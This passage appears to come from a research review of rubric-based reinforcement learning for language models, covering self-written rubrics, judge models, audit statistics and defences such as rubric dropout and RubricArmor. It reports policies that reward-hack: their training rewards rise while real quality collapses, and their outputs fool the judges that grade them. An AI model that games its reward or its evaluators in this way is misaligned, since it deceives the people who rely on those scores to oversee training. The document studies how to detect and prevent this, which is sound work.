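| Policy | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | LocalSearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
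| Before reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 50.8 | 73.8 | 81.8 |
| Round 1 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 57.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Round 2 | 72.4 | 38.3 | 36.2 | 56.5 | 74.3 | 83.5 |
| Round 3 | 72.4 | 39.5 | 36.4 | 55.8 | 78.0 | 85.3 |
| One round with GPT-5's rubrics | 73.7 | 43.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 80.3 |

Mei and colleagues describe this as specialization in reasoning followed by recovery on research tasks. The first part fits the results, since round 1 raised the average of the three multiple-choice tests from 68.8 to 72.8. But the average on the research benchmarks rose throughout, from 48.4 to 48.7, 49.0 and 49.4, so the policy was behind on research only compared with the one trained on GPT-5's rubrics, which averaged 51.3. The later improvement came almost entirely from ResearchQA.

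Many of the differences between rounds are also too small to interpret. Each test used at most 400 questions, which gives a GPQA score a standard error of about 2.5 points. An appendix lists a second set of scores for the round 3 policy, apparently measured under the same conditions, in which the GPQA score is 54.3 instead of 55.8.

The search tool was important in limiting drift because training and evaluation both used a fixed collection of relevant documents, which kept the policy close to useful evidence. With live web search, the round 3 policy's score fell from 72.6 to 65.8 on ResearchQA and from 39.9 to 31.7 on DeepResearchBench. Mei and colleagues consider the two sets of results consistent because the policy did well on the same benchmarks in both. But the drop is several times larger than the gains from the three rounds, and without live-search scores for the earlier policies, there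 is no way to tell whether those gains would hold outside the fixed collection.

The judge was a separate model, but it only applied the criteria, whether they were true or false. The rubric-writing prompt instructs the policy to treat its own research report as "ground truth," so the report's findings become the answer key, much as in EvoLM.

In one published case, a neurologist asked about preventing a stroke in a 72-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat. The round 1 rubric gave credit for recommending overlapping treatment with warfarin and a newer type of blood thinner, which Mei and colleagues say conflicts with standard practice. The round 2 rubric dropped that recommendation and added dosing rules for one of the newer drugs, and round 3 added advice on when to pause treatment before a procedure. The policy can evidently correct its own criteria, at least when it has documents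 to consult. A single chosen case isn't enough to tell whether corrections are more common than new errors.

Like EvoLM's criteria, DR-Rubric's became longer and more specific. Their average length rose from 14.7 words in round 1 to 23.6 in round 2, then fell to 21.7 in round 3. The share of rubrics with numerical thresholds rose from 3.8 to 41.7 percent, then slipped to 40.2 percent. These figures again come from matching text patterns, so they describe the wording of the criteria and don't show whether the thresholds are right.

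The biggest change in the criteria came in round 2, but training may not have caused it, because the system also changed how it did its research in that round. In round 1, a research framework called DeerFlow, which divides the work between a planner and several workers, collected the evidence. From round 2 on, the policy searched in a simpler loop of reasoning and tool use.

Mei and colleagues also tested whether the policy had improved only because it had trained for longer. They went back to the model from before reinforcement learning and trained it on the rubrics from a single round. When they used round 3's rubrics, the new policy closely matched the one that had been through all three rounds. This is good evidence that the later rubrics were useful apart from the extra training, and that three rounds had not yet tailored them to one policy.

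### Higher rewards and worse answers

More rounds led to collapse. Mei and colleagues deliberately continued the bootstrap with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to see where it would fail:

| Round | Average reward in training | Average on the three research benchmarks | Share of rewards at 0 or at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 0.195 |
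| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 0.249 |
| 5 | 0.19 | No usable model | 0.767 |

After round 4, the policy wrote fluent but off-topic text. Its score on DeepResearchBench fell from 42.1 to 5.1, while its training reward was the highest of any round. Mei and colleagues conclude that it had learned to satisfy surface preferences such as format and keyword coverage. In round 5, the four rollouts for each prompt became nearly identical, so GRPO had no differences left to learn from.

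This is the clearest case here of a proxy score rising while independent scores fall in a loop where the policy writes the criteria. The earlier rounds may be even more informative, because the reward doubled between rounds 1 and 3 while the benchmark average hardly moved. Either the policy was getting better at meeting criteria that had little to do with the benchmarks, or it was writing criteria that were easier for it to meet. Scoring the same answers with the rubrics from each round would help show which happened.

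Training also collapsed with the smaller 8B model, in round 4. Mei and colleagues propose stopping training when the share of extreme rewards passes 0.15 or twice the previous round's share, whichever is higher. This rule would have stopped the 30B run after round 3, one round before the benchmarks fell, and they report a similar warning with Qwen3-14B. The check is easy to compute, but it only detects rewards piling up at the ends of the scale, so it could miss a rubric that drifts toward the policy's style while still producing a wide range of scores.

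DR Tulu's main run, which lasted 4,000 steps, had a better outcome. It used persistent criteria, and outside models wrote the criteria and judged the answers. Its average on four research benchmarks rose from 59.6 at step 1,000 to 65.6 at the end, and all four scores improved. Shao and colleagues found that some results that looked flat at first improved with longer training.

Shao and colleagues found a mismatch between training reward and benchmark scores, but it is harder to interpret because the criteria kept changing. Deleting active criteria that every rollout meets removes easy points, so the reward can stay level while the policy improves. In DR-Rubric's bootstrap, the reward rose while the policy got worse. A reward curve from either system is therefore weak evidence of whether the policy improved unless the policy is also scored on a fixed set of criteria.

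### Missing controls and measures of style

The DR-Rubric policy may have collapsed simply because it was trained too much on a small set of prompts, rather than because of self-reference. By the end of round 4, it had made 20 passes over the same 1,000 prompts. A control run could make the same number of passes with GPT-5's rubrics. If that policy also collapsed, overtraining would be a likely explanation. If it didn't, the original policy's own criteria would be the main suspected cause.

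DR-Rubric also needs a run in which the policy writes criteria without any documents. Its rubrics may have stayed useful for so long because the policy had become a better judge of reports or because the fixed collection kept supplying the facts, and the existing rounds can't show which.

EvoLM uses no outside evidence, so the useful control would add some by having experts choose the better answer in each pair while keeping the policy, generator, judge and schedule the same. Li and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4.1 changes both which model writes the rubrics and whether that model is trained. Rubric-ARM did learn from outside labels, but it uses its own judge, and its generator stays fixed while the policy trains.

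Better controls would still not show whether the criteria are coming to favor the policy's own style. None of these records tracks habits such as section summaries or lists of coping strategies in both the answers and the criteria, so a longer criterion could be a better description of either quality or the policy's habits. Using early and late rubrics to score equally good answers from the policy and from other models would help distinguish these possibilities. Li and colleagues saved a copy of their model every 25 steps, so they could run this test on EvoLM without new training.

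## Human checks on model-written criteria

Someone who knows the subject could read a generated rubric and judge whether its criteria are true and important. Records of criteria becoming longer and more specific don't show this. But DR Tulu's roughly 9,000 prompts could have up to 45,000 active criteria at once, so people can check only a small sample. Their findings depend on how they choose the sample and what they have seen before they judge it.

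### Rubrics by people and by models

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference. They favored difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists, keeping only points of consensus. Models then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written from the instruction, or with the human one:

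| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven models were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. More computation didn't close this gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent accuracy with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, compared with 58.0 percent with its own full rubric. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the worse answer is less likely to look better.

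Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26 to 54 percent of the criteria written by human annotators. Between 54 and 76 percent of the generated criteria matched none of the human ones. The paper calls these hallucinations, although a criterion can be valid even if the annotators didn't think of it.

The models often wrote rubrics that ignored whether the task was possible. One user wanted Java code to convert SQL queries for another type of database and "handle all the cases," which isn't feasible. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this. The model's rubric required particular software libraries, and so favored code falsely presented as complete. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but didn't give an interest rate. The human rubric favored asking for the rate, while the model's favored an answer that assumed 3 percent.

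The models wrote their rubrics without reading any policy's answers, so these omissions aren't self-referential drift. They do show what a generator may miss from the start. If a policy always attempts impossible requests, comparing its rollouts won't reveal the missing criterion.

### Faults to look for

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, give reviewers a vocabulary for such faults, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). They developed it from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some by people and some by models. The examples here are invented:

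| Failure mode | Example for a report on fasting and blood pressure |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Is well written" |
| Ungrounded verification | "All trial results are correct," with nothing to check them against |
| Non-atomic | "Is accurate, clear and well cited" as a single item |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about blood pressure |
| Rigid | "Cites exactly six trials" |
| Redundant | Separate items for "clear" and "easy to understand" |
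| Hackable | "Lists at least ten benefits," with no check on relevance |
| Misaligned | "Provides a weekly meal plan" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for headings, 1 for the size of the effect |

Models are poor at finding these faults. Aich and colleagues inserted eight of the nine into 60 expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or report that there was none. It was right 56.7 percent of the time. It recognized only 18 percent of the clean rubrics as clean and never identified ungrounded verification.

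They also found that merging several criteria into one raised the criteria's average relevance, a common measure of quality. They warn that a generator rewarded for this measure would drift toward compound criteria. EvoLM used a different reward, but its rubrics also ended up with fewer and longer criteria, so an audit should check whether those criteria combine several requirements.

Rubrics written by people aren't a perfect standard either. Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. The "expert panel" that decided which criteria were essential was five personas played by GPT-5.5, so human experts would need to confirm the finding.

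*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five models to check physician-written rubrics for the types of fault RIFT defines. Each model judged between 1.6 and 41.9 percent of the rubrics to be hackable. The models barely agreed on which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30 for each type of fault (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed closely on whether an answer met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88. This is a good reason for people to spend more of their limited time checking the criteria and less rechecking whether answers meet them.

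### A second model as the checker

A cheaper option is to have a stronger model check the judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models on fixed medical or science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to questions from an outside benchmark. GPT-4o-mini gave the proxy score and Claude the gold score. The researchers tracked the gap between the two scores, as well as the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude failed.

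In the medical run with Qwen3-8B, the gold and proxy scores both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent. The gold score then fell while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues removed a random 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step, so that no criterion was a permanent target. All rollouts for a prompt still faced the same criteria. These are averages over steps 400 to 600 for Qwen3-8B:

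| Criteria dropped | Medical: gold | Medical: gap | Medical: overclaim | Science: gold | Science: gap | Science: overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

The training reward was between 97.6 and 98.0 percent in all three medical runs, so it didn't reveal the problem. The rubrics were fixed, so this was ordinary reward hacking rather than drift, but the same protocol could help detect drift because the benchmarks have their own rubrics. Its weakness is that a model still assigns the gold score. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in Claude couldn't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rose, but they acknowledge that errors that change along with the policy could.

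A second model is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each picked the better answer 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that one repeats the other's mistake is

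p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, a second judge would miss about 60 percent of the first one's errors, compared with 8 percent if their errors were independent.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate that n judges provide as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges with unrelated errors. For the three frontier models this is 1.4, and for a set of ten weaker judges with ρ = 0.21 it is about 3.5. Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more similar errors among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation within one company's models as between companies.

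Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared models as rubric judges with human raters on seven sets of graded criteria. On all seven, the models agreed with each other more than with people. When a classifier called Jev was confident but wrong, language models gave the same verdict 96 percent of the time, about twice as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may come from rating conventions that the human raters followed but the written criteria didn't state.

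Human graders make mistakes too, and the three-model panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues matched them about as well as they usually match each other. But a person's mistakes are more likely to differ from the judge's, which is useful because training steers the policy toward answers that models overrate. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), policies trained with reasoning models as judges produced outputs that also fooled the gold judge, with a win rate of 89.6 percent in creative writing.

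### How many checks are enough

Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen criteria and find no faults. If the true fault rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher at 95 percent confidence, n has to be large enough to bring this probability down to 0.05:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

For a 5 percent fault rate the answer is 59 checks, and for 1 percent it is 299. If the reviewers do find faults, the same claim takes a larger sample:

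| Faults found | Checks needed to rule out 5% | Checks needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Reviewers have to decide in advance how many items to sample and how many faults to tolerate. If they check more items only when the first sample has too many faults, the confidence level no longer holds. The human audit of CARE's reference answers passed 199 of 200, which rules out a fault rate above about 2.4 percent.

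The formula assumes that the checks are independent. Ten criteria from one rubric usually aren't, since a generator that misunderstands the prompt may get several of them wrong. If faults within a rubric have a correlation of 0.2, then by the formula for correlated judges, checking 60 criteria from six rubrics is equivalent to about 21 independent checks. Finding no faults would then rule out only fault rates above about 13 percent. Taking one criterion from each of 59 rubrics avoids the problem.

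The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every fault. If they catch only 70 percent of faults, 59 clean checks rule out a fault rate above about 7 percent, and it takes 85 clean checks to rule out a rate above 5 percent. Mixing some known faults into the sample would show what share the reviewers catch.

### Top-scoring answers and later checkpoints

Reviewers can miss a serious exploit when the overall fault rate is low. Suppose a policy writes eight reports for each of 1,000 prompts, and 40 of the 8,000 reports cite an invented trial that the judge accepts. A random sample of 59 reports has only about a 26 percent chance of including any of them. But if the invented trial makes each of those 40 the best-scoring report for its prompt, they account for 4 percent of the top reports, which are the ones GRPO reinforces most. A random sample of 59 top reports has about a 91 percent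 chance of including at least one.

Reviewers therefore need a random sample to estimate the overall fault rate and a top-scoring sample to look for exploits. Criteria that the policy has only recently started to meet also deserve extra attention, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak judge was often wrong about them.

A clean result also goes out of date as training continues. In the medical run without dropout, a check at step 240 would have evaluated the policy at its best. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment with eight biases deliberately added to judges. Policies exploited six of the eight, after 68 to 478 steps. Repeated checks each need a larger sample if reviewers want to be confident in all the conclusions at once. To rule out a 5 percent fault rate at ten checkpoints with 95 percent confidence overall, reviewers need 104 clean checks at each one, instead of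 the 59 needed for a single checkpoint.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that could help decide when to check. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. In their four main runs, the signal had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the stronger panel's scores. It would be less reliable under drift, because the difference also shrinks when the rubric starts to describe what the policy already does.

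### Criteria written before any answer

None of these sample sizes help with an omission that reviewers don't notice. If all eight fasting reports fail to mention that a key trial was retracted, someone who reads the reports and then the rubric may think the criteria fit well. Reviewers could approve 299 rubrics this way and miss the same kind of omission in each one.

A better check would start with the prompt alone, as RubricBench did:

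1. Two experts independently write criteria for a random sample of prompts. They can search the literature, but they don't see the policy's answers or the generated rubric.
2. They compare their lists with the generated rubric and count which of their criteria it lacks.
3. They decide whether each generated criterion missing from their lists is useful, trivial or wrong, so that a good idea from the generator doesn't count as a fault.
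4. They repeat the comparison with rubrics from later in training, keeping their original lists.

If later rubrics omit more of the experts' criteria and include more trivial criteria that match the policy's habits, that would be direct evidence of drift.

The overlap between the two experts' lists gives a rough estimate of how many criteria both missed. If one lists eight criteria, the other lists six, and four appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, two more than the ten they found. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that estimates based on independent errors fail when models share errors. The same is true of experts, so the estimate will be too low if, for example, neither thinks of retractions.

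Experts should also compare answers before they read the rubric. The model evaluators used by Mahmoud and colleagues preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of medical prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4 percent when they didn't. A rubric could easily influence people in the same way. Including a good answer from outside the policy, with its source hidden, would give experts something to compare the policy's habits with.

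An expert can test a specific suspicion about a rubric by making small edits to reports and rescoring them. For example, the expert could add a sentence about the retraction to one report and delete the section summaries from another. If the first report's score stays the same and the second's falls, the rubric wrongly gives credit for summaries but not for mentioning the retraction.

Some rubric faults can be found before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Rubric Dropout team) has a model write an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. If a second model call confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric asked only for the capital of France, so an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric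 also checked the location.

RubricArmor raised average accuracy on nine sets of answer pairs from 70.1 to 77.1 percent. Accuracy reached only 71.7 percent when the model described possible defects without writing a defective answer, so most of the gain depended on the written examples. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

RubricArmor's weakness is that a model confirms the defects. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), which tests rubrics on tasks that have no honest solution, changing only the checker's configuration raised the measured rate of successful exploitation from 33.3 to 75.6 percent. The rubrics, answers and judge scores stayed the same. A person could review a sample of RubricArmor's proposed defects, including some that the model rejected. Training would still require new checks, because the policy may find exploits that the attacking model didn't.

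### Disagreement and open verdicts

Reviewers may disagree because a rubric doesn't settle which answer is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other is shorter and recommends one option. Each meets two of four criteria. Depending on the weights, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30 or loses by the same margin.

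Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol judge 400 comparisons in which each answer was better on some criteria, without specifying how to weigh the criteria. It picked a winner in 176 cases, and in 119 of those it did so without stating the trade-off it had assumed. They call this behavior silent value completion.

Training rubrics usually have weights, so the total score determines a winner. The value judgment then lies in the weights, which the generator produces in EvoLM. These weights could drift toward the policy's habits even if the wording of the criteria never changed. Reviewers could check for this by setting a range of acceptable weights for each criterion and seeing whether the same report wins throughout the range. If it does, the rubric supports the verdict; otherwise, people need to decide the trade-off.

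Even a clear rule can give different results when different people supply the scores. Pan and colleagues used data from people who scored pairs of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then chose an overall winner. Under the researchers' rule, an answer won only if it was better on at least one quality and worse on none. The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6 percent of 2,707 cases when applied to that rater's own scores, and in 28.8 percent when applied to the average scores of three other raters. The gap was similar with a single other rater's scores.

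When a reviewer rejects a verdict, the rubric may be wrong or the reviewer may have different standards. Two reviewers should rate at least part of the sample independently, and the audit should report their disagreements instead of averaging their ratings. The claim that 59 clean checks rule out a 5 percent fault rate makes most sense for faults that reviewers can check against evidence, such as a wrong dose or a criterion that penalizes what it should reward. If experts disagree on 20 percent of judgments about depth, no sample size will establish a 5 percent fault rate for depth.

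Disagreement can also help direct human effort. In another dataset, Pan and colleagues chose winners by giving four human-rated criteria equal weight. About 8 percent of the verdicts changed when the weights varied within a reasonable range, but these accounted for 54 percent of the cases where the verdict contradicted the person's overall choice.
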